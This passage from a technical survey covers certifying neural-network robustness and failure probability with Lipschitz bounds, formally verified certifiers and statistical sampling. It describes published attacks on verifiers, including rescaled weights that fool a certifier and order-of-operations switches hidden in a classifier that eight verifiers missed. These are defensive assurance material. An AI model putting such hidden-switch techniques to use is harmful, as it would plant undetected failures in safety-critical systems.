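Testing may not reveal the error. In the two-unit network, the product of the layer norms is 3.25 even with the false value. The true Lipschitz constant is only 2.24, so no test would exceed the incorrect bound. With orthogonal layers, the product is much closer to the true constant, so testing is more likely to reveal such a mistake.

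Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm of W from above. The spectral norm of WᵀW is the square of the spectral norm of W, and a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The Frobenius norm of WᵀW is √31 ≈ 5.568, so its square root, 2.360, is a valid upper bound on the spectral norm of W. Applying the same step to WᵀW tightens the bound to 2.306. The analyst can stop at any point and still have a sound bound.

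### A formally verified certifier

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports programming errors in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues, which used power iteration to estimate norms. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the length of each vector before rescaling it, which made the estimated norm too small when the weights were small. Tobler and colleagues exploited this by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next, which leaves a ReLU network's function essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test digits were both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the digits it had certified.

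Another error made the program certify an input at every radius if its output scores were all equal, although such an input lies on a decision boundary. An analyst could therefore have obtained false certificates from a sound theorem, whereas the error in the original LipSDP was in the theorem itself.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks code against a written specification. They proved that the program's Gram iteration never returns less than the true norm, and that the resulting numbers bound how much the difference between any two class scores can change. They also proved that whenever the program certifies an output at radius ε, every input within ε of the original receives the same class. The program calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic introduces no untracked rounding.

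The proof takes some standard results of linear algebra as axioms, including the two that Gram iteration relies on. It covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and it assumes that the network itself runs in real arithmetic. An assessor also has to trust Dafny and its compiler.

The norm calculation took 17 minutes for a network that classifies handwritten digits and 19 hours for one that classifies the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. After that, certifying each output took about 8 milliseconds. The program certified 95.74% of the digits at a radius of 0.3 and 46.12% of the photographs at 0.141. Both percentages were at most 0.3 percentage points lower than the unverified certifier's.

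### Rounding is not Lipschitz continuous

Single-precision numbers (float32) have 24 significant bits, so neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart. In exact arithmetic, (x + 1,000,000) − 1,000,000 equals x and has a slope of 1. In float32, an input of 0.031 gives 0 and an input of 0.032 gives 0.0625, so the output changes 62.5 times as much as the input. Closer inputs on either side of the jump give an even larger ratio, so using a larger Lipschitz constant is the wrong way to account for rounding.

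The analyst can instead bound the rounding error separately. Let f̂ be the computed output, and suppose that it differs from the exact output f by at most E throughout the domain. Then

|f̂(x) − f̂(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ + 2E.

If f never falls when one input rises, f̂ can fall by at most 2E when that input rises. For the train's estimator, this amount counts towards the tolerance τ. A 16-bit format (float16) stores numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 in steps of 2, so rounding the final estimate alone can contribute 1 m to E. This adds 2 m to the bound of 2E, which then cannot guarantee a τ of 1 m.

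Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so a ReLU network with only non-negative weights stays exactly monotone in floating point, barring overflow, if it always adds its terms in the same order. The Lipschitz network with a linear term has no such guarantee, because its output is flat wherever the network part falls at its maximum rate, and rounding can make the output decrease slightly there.

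### Published failures

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They darkened a test image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the class. Further random adjustments of about 10⁻⁷ per pixel were often enough to alter it. They tried 64 images on each of five implementations of the same networks and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these successes, 32 were with the Winograd algorithm, a fast convolution method that has larger rounding errors.

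Jia and Rinard reject verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the difference covers the floating-point error. Their attack needed specially darkened images, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples within the certified radius of unaltered test images.

Lipschitz certificates are usually conservative, but this does not always protect them from floating-point error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the Dafny certifier's networks and found pairs of inputs that refuted its certificates, though only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found no failures at the normal radii.

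He then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the output layer. This hardly changed the function the network computes in exact arithmetic. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 images, but the search now refuted 24 of those certificates at the normal radius. After a similar change to the CIFAR-10 network, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

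For float32 networks trained in-house, these results suggest that rounding is a minor risk, but developers still have to bound it. Weights from an outside supplier call for more caution, because neither a good test score nor a certificate based on real arithmetic would reveal such manipulation.

### A certificate that includes rounding

Murray also derives a bound on the rounding error. The error entering a layer grows by at most roughly the layer's norm, and the layer adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. His certifier checks that no number overflows and then requires, for every competing class,

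computed margin − L · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original input and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. The developers can tighten both terms before deployment by running the network in double precision (float64) and measuring the values inside it. Murray also runs the Gram iteration in float64 and adds a bound on its rounding error, which shortens the norm calculation from hours to seconds.

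| Images | Time for norms, exact fractions | Time for norms, float64 | Certified, real arithmetic | Certified, float32 | Certified, float32 with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17 min | 5.5 s | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 20 min | 10.3 s | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19 h | 19.5 s | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the inputs are about 200 times as large as the certified radius, so the rounding allowance uses up more of the margin. A network of the same design lost only 1.16 percentage points on handwritten characters, where the inputs are 35 times as large as the radius, so the size of the network does not explain the loss.

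The certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier attacks, but it certified nothing in float16. The theory also requires an activation function that introduces no rounding, so it covers ReLU but not the sigmoid.

### Hardware, number formats and scaling

The result of floating-point addition can depend on the order of the terms. In float64, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) used such sums to hide a switch in a digit classifier. When the result of the sum changed, the network misclassified almost everything.

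One of their networks had an accuracy of 0.11% on a graphics processor when PyTorch processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time. All eight verifiers they tested missed a switch triggered by numerical precision and the hardest of three switches triggered by the order of operations. None of the eight combinations of library, hardware and batch size they tested activated this hardest switch, so testing the network on the target computer would not have revealed it either.

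Szász and colleagues conclude that a sound verifier needs strong assumptions about the deployment environment, such as a known and fixed order of operations. Murray's error bound for a sum of products holds for any order, but it assumes standard rounding. Some software violates that assumption by replacing extremely small numbers with zero. TensorFlow does this in float32, so Murray ran his tests with other code. The safety case should therefore record the library, compiler settings, processor and batch size, and a change to any of them should trigger a new comparison of outputs.

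Quantisation stores the weights, and often the values passed between layers, as small integers. The rounding can change the sign of a slope. For positive x, the function 1.04 · ReLU(1.04x) − ReLU(1.07x) has a slope of about 0.01. After rounding the weights to one decimal place, the slope is 1.0 − 1.1 = −0.1. Developers therefore have to repeat the proof for the quantised network, with a verifier that models its arithmetic. Quantisation also has an advantage, because integer sums are exact unless they overflow, so the order of addition does not change the result. Jia and Rinard suggest quantisation as one way to make the verifier and the running program agree.

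A scaling error can be dangerous without violating either proven property. Suppose the train's estimator is designed for speeds divided by 80, but the installed software divides them by 100. Every slope in physical units becomes smaller and keeps its sign, so the Lipschitz bound and monotonicity still hold. But at 60 m/s the network receives the input for 48 m/s. With the weakest brakes, even a perfect network would return 1,440 m instead of 2,250 m. Comparing a few outputs of the complete component with trusted distances would reveal the error.

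### Proofs that a small program can check

Formally verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, according to Tobler and colleagues. Large solvers are therefore poor candidates for formal verification. The alternative is to let an untrusted solver search for a proof and to verify only a small program that checks the result.

LipSDP produces a suitable certificate, because its multipliers λᵢ and the bound L are enough to check the matrix inequality in exact arithmetic. For the two-unit network, suppose the solver returns λ₁ = 1.13, λ₂ = 4.5 and L = 2.25. The exact check fails because the matrix has a slightly negative eigenvalue, so these multipliers do not prove the bound, although 2.25 is a valid bound. If the analyst raises L to 2.26, the check succeeds.

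Monotonicity proofs can take a similar form. On the box with x₁ from −1 to 1 and x₂ from 0.1 to 1, the two-unit network could only have a negative slope in x₁ if the first unit were off and the second on. That would require

−2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0.1.

Multiplying these conditions by 1, 2 and 3 and adding them gives 0 ≥ 0.3, which is impossible. The certificate for this case is just the three multipliers. A solver may take hours to find the multipliers for thousands of cases, but a checker only has to add the inequalities and confirm that the list of cases is complete.

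Murray developed his proofs with generative AI and had the proof assistant Rocq check every step, so he could concentrate his own review on the definitions, axioms and final theorems. Rocq does not check the certifier that produced his results, which is a separate program of about 2,000 lines of Python. Code of this kind may still contain errors, and the safety argument has to include a probability for them.

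### Reusing a proof after a change

*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) gives conditions under which developers can reuse most of an earlier proof that a network's output always stays within a safe set. For each layer, the developers store a set that contains every value the layer can produce. After retraining, they check that each new layer's outputs stay within its stored set for every input in the previous layer's stored set, and that the last layer's outputs are still safe. These checks are small and can run in parallel.

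If only the input domain grows, the old proof can be reused from any layer where the values are shown to stay within the stored set. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, two inputs originally range from −1 to 1, and the stored interval for a unit in the second layer is 0 to 12. When the upper limit of both inputs rises to 1.1, interval arithmetic gives a maximum of 12.4, which is outside the stored interval. An exact calculation for the first two layers gives a maximum of 6.2, so the rest of the old proof still applies. In tests on a model vehicle, reuse cut verification time to as little as 0.16% of the original.

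The same idea works for Lipschitz bounds and monotonicity. For a Lipschitz bound, developers can try the old LipSDP multipliers on the new weights. If retraining changes the weight 2 in the two-unit network to 2.01, the multipliers 1.13 and 4.5 still prove a bound of 2.27. For monotonicity, developers can keep the old division into sub-boxes and recalculate only the slope ranges.

Cheng and Yan also use a Lipschitz bound to extend a proof to new inputs. If every new input is within 0.02 of the old domain and the bound L is 100, the output can leave its old range by at most 2. An old range of 1 to 8 then widens to at most −1 to 10, which is acceptable if all outputs from −10 to 10 are safe.

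This argument requires a Lipschitz bound that also holds on the enlarged domain. For the train, a bound of 105 m per m/s proved for speeds up to 80 m/s does not apply at 85 m/s. With the weakest brakes, the true slope at 85 m/s is 106 m per m/s, so an accurate network would exceed the bound.

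## From a Lipschitz bound to a failure probability

To bound the pfd from a proven Lipschitz bound, the analyst also needs inputs with trusted answers, an assumption about how the correct answer changes near those inputs, and a sample from the operational profile.

### The certified ball

Suppose a classifier correctly labels an image x₀ as a stop sign with a margin m of 0.8, and the margin has a proven Lipschitz bound L of 4. At a distance d from x₀, the margin is at least 0.8 − 4d, so it stays positive and the decision stays the same at every distance below m/L = 0.2. The inputs within that distance form a *certified ball*.

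With more than two classes, a separate bound for each pair of scores can give a larger ball than one bound shared by all pairs. Suppose the score for "stop" is 0.8 higher than the score for "give way" and 1.5 higher than the score for "no entry", and the two score differences have Lipschitz bounds of 4 and 10. The "give way" score cannot exceed the "stop" score within a distance of 0.8/4 = 0.2, and the "no entry" score cannot exceed it within 1.5/10 = 0.15, so the radius is 0.15. Using the larger bound for both pairs would reduce the radius to 0.8/10 = 0.08.

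*Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) builds such a pairwise test into the classifier. The classifier raises each other class's score by an upper bound on how much that score could gain on the leading one within a chosen radius. If the leading class is then no longer ahead, the classifier outputs an extra label, ⊥, instead of a class. The bounds are products of layer norms, so they may be loose and cause unnecessary rejections. The norms are estimated by power iteration, so a safety argument would have to recompute them with a sound method.

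Some rejections are unavoidable because, as *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) points out, any classifier that does not give the same answer everywhere has inputs arbitrarily close to a decision boundary. If a vehicle responds to ⊥ by slowing down safely, a rejection delays the vehicle but does not count as a dangerous failure.

### From a stable decision to a correct one

A certified ball guarantees that the network's decision is the same throughout the ball, but that decision may be wrong. If the network misclassifies the centre x₀, it also misclassifies every input in the ball that has the same true label. The analyst therefore needs a trusted label for x₀, and the true label must be constant throughout the ball. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use *astuteness* to mean robustness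 with respect to the true label rather than to the label the network gives.

The true label can change within a small distance. For example, a distant traffic light may occupy one pixel, with red and green colour values that each differ by 0.1 between the two signals. Changing the signal from green to red then moves the image by √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. A certified ball of radius 0.2 around the green-light image therefore contains the red-light image, so a network that classifies the green light correctly is guaranteed to classify the red light as green.

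For a component that estimates a number, the analyst can replace the constant label with a Lipschitz bound for the *reference function* g, the true or trusted function that the network f should reproduce. If f has the bound L₁ and g has the bound L₂, then

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x₀) − g(x₀)| + (L₁ + L₂) · ‖x − x₀‖.

The bounds add up because the network's output could fall while the true value rises.

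In the train example, the true stopping distance changes by at most 100 m per m/s of speed and 5,000 m per m/s² of deceleration. Suppose the network has proven bounds of 105 and 5,200 in the same units, so the error changes by at most 205 m per m/s and 10,200 m per m/s². The component fails if its estimate is more than 200 m too short. If the estimate is at most 20 m too short at a trusted input, there is a margin of at least 180 m. Moving by up to 0.4 m/s and 0.008 m/s² from that input changes the error by at most 82 + 82 = 164 m, so the component does not fail anywhere in the rectangle those limits define around the input.

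A grid of 100 × 25 such rectangles covers the operating domain. With 2,500 trusted distances, from measurements or a validated simulation, the developers could rule out failure on every input in the domain. The remaining probability of failure would come from inputs outside the domain and from doubt about the bounds and the trusted distances.

### Supporting the label assumption

Image classification has no equivalent of the stopping-distance formula from which to derive a bound on the ground truth, so Dong and colleagues rely on *r-separation*, the observation that images of different classes in real datasets are at least 2r apart. They cite earlier measurements in which r was three to seven times the radius that robustness studies normally use.

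An analyst can estimate the separation by finding the two closest recorded inputs with different labels. More data can only reduce this minimum, so it may overstate the true separation. In a two-dimensional example, Dong and colleagues obtained a minimum of 0.004013 and chose cells 0.004 wide. The cells are only 0.3% narrower than the minimum, so one new pair of differently labelled points slightly closer together could bring the minimum below the cell width. If two classes touch, their separation is zero.

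One counterexample refutes the label assumption, so the analyst should search for one, first among recorded inputs and then by trying to construct an input of another class inside a ball. Random checks can also support the assumption. If experts label n randomly chosen operating inputs from the certified region and all have the expected label, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of exceptions is about 3/n. Supporting a pfd of 10⁻⁵ would therefore take about 300,000 labels, as many as testing the component directly.

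The proof therefore reduces the number of labels needed only if the assumption has other support, such as knowledge of the sensor and the scene. Suppose the component only has to recognise a traffic light when the lamp covers at least 50 pixels. With the same colour difference as before, changing the signal moves the image by at least √(50 × 0.02) = 1, five times the radius of the ball. The operating domain must then exclude lamps too far away to cover 50 pixels, and another part of the system has to detect when a lamp is too small.

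### Counting operating inputs outside the certified region

Let the certified region C be the union of all certified balls around correctly classified inputs with trusted labels. If the proof and the label assumption hold, every failure lies outside C, so the pfd is at most the probability that an input falls outside C.

The analyst can estimate this mass without knowing the correct answers for the operating inputs, because a computer only has to check whether each input lies in one of the balls. Suppose that 120 of 1,000,000 inputs drawn independently from the operational profile lie outside. The observed share is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and the exact binomial upper bound at 95% confidence is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is also a bound on the pfd. With the same number of inputs, a claim that the pfd is below 10⁻⁵ would require that at most four lie outside.

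An operating input has to lie in a ball around one of the trusted inputs. A large margin gives the operating input a certified ball of its own, but this is not enough, because the network may be wrong there despite the large margin, and without a label nobody would notice.

Counting all 120 inputs as failures is pessimistic, since the network probably classifies many of them correctly. If experts label only these 120 and find no error, all 1,000,000 demands count as successes, 120 because of the labels and 999,880 because of the proof. The 95% bound on the pfd then falls to 3 × 10⁻⁶. With one error, it would be 4.7 × 10⁻⁶.

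### Testing only outside the certified region

The analyst can also concentrate the tests where the proof does not apply. Suppose C is known to contain 90% of the probability. If 1,000 independent tests outside C reveal no failure, the probability of failure on an input outside C is at most 3 × 10⁻³ at 95% confidence. Only 10% of demands fall there, so the pfd is at most 0.1 × 3 × 10⁻³ = 3 × 10⁻⁴. The same number of failure-free tests drawn from the whole profile would show only that the pfd is at most 3 × 10⁻³.

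These tests must follow the operational profile restricted to inputs outside C. The simplest way to obtain 1,000 of them is to draw about 10,000 operating inputs and discard those inside C. The result is the same as for 10,000 ordinary tests, because the proof shows that the 9,000 or so discarded inputs would pass. If the developers instead choose interesting cases by hand, they may find more faults, but the calculation no longer applies.

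| Evidence, with no failure found | New labels | 95% bound on the pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 inputs from the whole profile, all labelled | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| 1,000 inputs from the whole profile, labelled only outside a 90% region | about 100 | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| 1,000 inputs from outside a 90% region | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000,000 unlabelled inputs, 120 of them outside | none | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The same inputs, with the 120 labelled | 120 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

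### Fixing the region before drawing the data

All of these calculations require the developers to fix C before drawing the operating inputs. Suppose they label a million inputs, certify a ball around each correctly classified input, and then count how many of the same million lie outside C. If the network made no mistakes on them, the count is zero even if every ball has a radius of only 10⁻⁹, in which case almost all new inputs would lie outside C.

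A less obvious error is to add balls around the 120 uncertified inputs and report that none remain uncertified. The developers can use those inputs to enlarge C, but they then need a fresh sample to estimate the uncertified mass. To guard against this error, they can store the network, the trusted inputs and the radii with a checksum before collecting the sample. Retraining changes the margins and radii, and the old sample remains usable only if it influenced neither the new network nor the new region.

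### A tightened bound that does not hold

According to the table, a proof does not lower the bound when the tests come from the whole profile and reveal no failure. It only reduces the number of labels. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, claim a larger benefit. They start from a standard result: after n independent tests, the true error rate R exceeds the observed rate by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. They then assume a verified region, chosen independently of the tests, that has probability p and contains no errors. For large n, their new allowance is approximately

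√(ln(1/δ) / (2n(1 + p))),

so a region with half the probability would make the allowance about 18% smaller.

The proof of this theorem contains a mistake. The proof adds up the differences between R and each test result, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For a test inside the verified region, the result is 0 and the difference is R, but the proof leaves this term out. It also takes the average error rate of tests outside the region to be R, when it is R/(1 − p). The theorem therefore does not account for chance variation in the number of tests that fall outside the region.

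A simple case shows that the theorem itself is false, not just its proof. Let p be 0.577, and suppose the network is wrong on every input outside the region, so R is 42.3%. The observed error rate is then the share of tests that fall outside the region. With 10,000 tests and δ = 0.001, the theorem gives an allowance of 1.48 percentage points. The observed rate falls below R by more than this with a probability of about 0.14%, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 0.1%. For δ = 10⁻⁶, the probability is about 11 times the limit. At 95% confidence the theorem's bound holds in this example, so a quick simulation at that level would not reveal the error.

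Walker and Lomuscio do not test a trained network. They also overstate how many extra tests the alternative would take. The standard allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests, so halving it takes four times as many tests, an increase of 300%, not the 4,300% they give. An assessor should not accept a failure probability derived from their theorem.

Their suggestion to estimate an unknown p from a separate sample and use the lower confidence limit is still useful. Suppose 900,000 of 1,000,000 sampled inputs lie inside C. At 97.5% confidence, at most 10.06% of the probability lies outside. If 1,000 tests outside C produce no failures, the error rate there is at most 3.7 × 10⁻³ at 97.5% confidence. Multiplying the two bounds gives a pfd of at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, with an overall confidence of at least 95%.

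### Choosing where to evaluate a Lipschitz function

A regular grid wastes trusted answers where the network is far from failing. *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (Bernard, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs fewer of them. It applies to any function h on a unit cube with a known Lipschitz bound L in the maximum norm, where failure means that h exceeds a threshold T. For the train, h could be the true distance minus the estimate, with T = 200 m.

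The algorithm evaluates h at the centre of a cube with side s. Every point of the cube is at most s/2 from the centre, which leaves three possibilities:

- If h is above T + Ls/2 at the centre, the whole cube fails.
- If h is below T − Ls/2 at the centre, the whole cube is safe.
- Otherwise the cube is undecided, and the algorithm halves it in every dimension and repeats the test on each part.

The probability of the failing cubes is a lower bound on the failure probability. Adding the probability of the undecided cubes gives an upper bound.

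Bernard and colleagues demonstrate this on a function of one variable with L ≈ 1.61, T = 1.3 and a failure probability of 2.08 × 10⁻³. The first evaluations, at 1/4 and 3/4, show that the lower half of the interval is safe. After four rounds and eight evaluations, the function is known to be safe below 12/16 and to fail above 13/16, and only the interval between them is undecided. The lower bound is then 1.3 × 10⁻³. The paper gives the upper bound as 2.5 × 10⁻³, but its input distribution implies 3.5 × 10⁻³, which matches the stated gap of 2.2 × 10⁻³ between the bounds. Eight random tests would almost certainly have found no failure and would have supported a much weaker upper bound of 31%.

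The algorithm needs no knowledge of the failure region beyond L. If the probabilities of the cubes are unknown, the analyst can estimate them from samples of the inputs without evaluating h again, as with the uncertified mass. The confidence level must then account for the sampling error. Only the upper bound matters in a safety argument, so undecided cubes count as failures.

### The cell-based reliability model

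The method of Dong and colleagues also divides the input space, but it estimates a failure rate in each cell instead of proving that failures are absent. The pfd, which they call the probability of misclassification per random input, is

pfd = Σ Qᵢ · λᵢ,

where Qᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i and λᵢ is the failure rate within that cell. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells small enough for each to have a single true label.
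2. Estimate every Qᵢ from recorded data. The usual tool is kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each data point and adds up the curves.
3. Estimate every λᵢ by running the network on random inputs from the cell.
4. Add the products and calculate a confidence bound from the variances of the estimates.

The running example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network classifies points on a unit square as if they were red and green traffic lights. The example divides the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. A cell takes the label of the data it contains, but if those labels differ, the model sets the cell's failure rate to 1. If a cell contains no data, a vote among the network's classifications of random points determines its label.

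This vote misses some failures. If the network has learned a boundary 0.02 away from the true one, a strip five cells wide lies on the wrong side. In the empty cells of that strip, every vote is for the same wrong label, so the model assigns a failure rate of zero. Dong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. A safety argument should instead set the failure rate of an empty cell to 1 unless a certified ball around a trusted input covers it.

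The confidence bound is also too optimistic because it relies on all cell estimates being independent. The bell curves in the example have a standard deviation of 0.2, or 50 cell widths, so neighbouring cells get almost the same error. If 2,500 cells have the same error, the standard deviation of their total is 50 times what it would be if the errors were independent. Curves this wide can also place some probability outside the unit square, so the analyst should check that the Qᵢ add up to 1.

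Dong and colleagues also applied the model to two other sets of synthetic points (one sparse, one dense), handwritten digits, and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they compared the model's estimate with the ordinary test error and with an average over cells that ignores the operational profile. They then did case studies on a simulated underwater vehicle and a physical ground vehicle. The article also includes templates for the safety argument.

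For images, there are far too many cells to evaluate, so the method evaluates only balls around a random selection of recorded images. It estimates the density of images in the compressed space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them, and weights each ball's failure rate in proportion to that density. But if the recorded images already follow the operational profile, which is an assumption of the model, this counts common images twice, because they appear more often and also get more weight. Suppose 90% of demands never fail and the other 10% fail one time in ten, so the pfd is 1%. If both groups are equally spread out, the weighted estimate is about 0.12%. The balls also do not cover inputs far from every recorded image.

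Lipschitz certificates can make the model more rigorous. If certified balls cover an entire cell, its λᵢ is zero. If they cover 70% of the cell and inputs are uniformly distributed within it, λᵢ is at most 0.3. Dong and colleagues also suggest using formal proofs this way, but they set λᵢ to the covered share when they must have meant the uncovered share.

Cells can also follow the structure of the network. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) divide the images into classes according to how the layers process them, and use statistical tests to estimate the remaining error probability with an upper confidence limit. For obstacle detection on driverless freight trains, they calculate that three redundant two-channel detectors, all of which must agree, could keep the hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour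 at speeds up to 120 km/h. This result requires that the channels fail independently.

### Probabilistic Lipschitz continuity

Large networks often have no useful Lipschitz bound for the whole domain. *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Sarangmath et al.) therefore requires the bound to hold only for most pairs of inputs. If x and x′ are random inputs at most r apart, the inequality ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k · ‖x − x′‖ must hold with probability at least 1 − ε.

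Their algorithm, PROLIP, represents the operational profile with a generative network, which turns normally distributed random numbers into realistic inputs. PROLIP takes a box of these random numbers, computes a second box that contains every input the generator can produce from them, and bounds the Lipschitz constant of f on that second box. A search procedure, which Mangal and colleagues only sketch, repeats this for many boxes of random numbers and adds up the probabilities of those for which the bound is at most k.

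Probabilities are easy to calculate for boxes of random numbers. An interval from −2 to 2 contains 95.4% of a standard normal distribution. The corresponding box contains 91% of the probability for two random numbers, 63% for ten, and less than 1% for 100. The calculation is exact for the generator, but it assigns zero probability to inputs the generator cannot produce, however common they are in use.

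PROLIP bounds the probability of an unstable pair, not the pfd. To use it in a safety argument, the analyst would still have to connect the stable inputs to trusted labels. The local Lipschitz bounds could make this connection, because they give a radius for each trusted input inside a proved box.

### Sampling for global robustness

In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) sample random inputs instead of covering the input space. For each input, they record the network's confidence and the distance to the nearest input with a different class, which they get from a verifier or an adversarial attack. If no sampled input above a given confidence has a distance below ρ, they conclude that such inputs are rare in general. The required sample size does not depend on the number of pixels, because the argument uses only these two numbers.

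In the main experiments with attacks, Blohm and colleagues drew 989,534 images per run. At 99% statistical confidence, a sample of this size can show that fewer than 1% of the inputs the network classifies confidently enough have a distance below ρ, as long as at least 1% of all inputs reach that confidence threshold. The sample is so large because the result holds for all distances and confidence thresholds at once. If the developers fixed one distance and one threshold in advance, about 53,000 images would be enough.

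The 230 experiments covered 40 networks, the largest with about 10 million parameters. In 211 experiments, the result was consistent with separate test images. Some of the 19 exceptions probably occurred because the samples were validation images with added random noise. CIFAR-10 contains only 60,000 images, so the nearly one million noisy copies were not independent demands.

An adversarial attack also gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest input that changes the network's decision. A closer one may exist, so a result based on attacks does not certify robustness. Even with a sound verifier, the method bounds only how often the network lacks robustness. A robust decision can still be wrong, so the developers would also have to label the sampled inputs, and those labels would support an ordinary bound on the pfd without any robustness check.

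### The number of balls grows with the dimension

A proof that covers a region has no such independence from the number of inputs. In the maximum norm, a ball of radius 0.05 is a cube with side 0.1. Covering a domain where every input runs from 0 to 1 takes 10 such cubes along each side:

| Number of inputs | Balls of radius 0.05 | Balls of radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 25 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 125 |
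| 10 | 10¹⁰ | about 10⁷ |

Each ball needs a trusted answer at its centre. A team could obtain 1,000 answers, but 10 billion would take over 300 years at one per second. Euclidean balls of the same radius are smaller, so at least 4 × 10¹² would be needed in ten dimensions, based on volume alone. Halving the Lipschitz bound doubles the radius, which reduces the number of balls by a factor of 8 in three dimensions and about 1,000 in ten.

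The recursive method helps less as the dimension grows. Bernard and colleagues prove that, with two or more inputs, the gap between their bounds shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d−1)), where n is the number of evaluations and d the number of inputs. Halving the gap takes about twice as many evaluations with two inputs and 512 times as many with ten. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate under the same assumptions. A faster method would therefore need further assumptions about the function, such as monotonicity.

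The balls only have to cover inputs that occur in use, which may be a small part of the domain. If ten sensor readings all depend closely on speed and load, a few hundred balls might contain nearly all of the probability. Counting the operating inputs that fall outside C would test whether they do, and the accuracy of this test does not depend on the input dimension.

Camera images do not benefit in the same way. The slight random noise considered earlier moves a colour image by about 3.9, so a ball of radius 0.2 around one photograph would almost never contain another photograph of the same scene. Even with millions of labelled images, the uncertified mass would be close to 1. Developers could instead define the balls over a few image features, but the proof would then have to include the program that extracts those features.

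## Input noise and a changed operational profile

Certified balls account for the worst change of a given size, but random noise is rarely in the worst direction. A Lipschitz bound can therefore limit the effect of noise that moves an input far outside its ball. It also limits how much the failure probability can rise when inputs in use are distributed differently from the test inputs.

### Gaussian noise

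Suppose that a camera adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, and that a classifier's margin f has a proven Euclidean Lipschitz bound L. The probability that the margin falls t or more below its mean is then

P(f(X) ≤ E[f(X)] − t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2L²σ²)).

The same limit holds for the probability of exceeding the mean by t. *Lipschitz Concentration and Gaussian Comparison* (Chen and Cai, 2022) gives a limit twice as large for deviating by t in either direction.

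The formula does not depend on the number of pixels. The inputs whose margin is at least the median have a total probability of at least 1/2, and every input within a distance t/L of them has a margin no more than t below the median. Among all sets with a probability of 1/2, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when it grows by a given distance. The probability of the inputs that remain outside is therefore at most the probability that a single Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by t/(Lσ) standard deviations. The formula above is the corresponding result for the mean.

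If the mean margin is 0.5, the classifier fails when the margin falls by t = 0.5. With σ = 0.05 and L = 2, the failure probability is at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. With L = 3, it is at most 3.9 × 10⁻³, so a Lipschitz bound 1.5 times looser raises the bound on failure probability by a factor of about 1,000.

With a margin of 0.5 and an L of 2, the certified ball has a radius of 0.25. This noise moves a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels by about 19, which is far outside the ball, so the ball is useless here, but the formula still applies. Camera noise also doesn't change the road sign itself, so the analyst doesn't need to assume that images of different classes are far apart.

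This result applies to a single scene. Across the scenes encountered in operation, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most q + 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ if the mean margin is at least 0.5 in all but a fraction q of them.

### Estimating the mean margin

The mean margin under noise can be lower than the margin of the noise-free image by as much as Lσ√n, where n is the number of inputs. This difference is about 39 for the colour image, so a noise-free margin of 0.5 does not guarantee that the mean margin under noise is positive.

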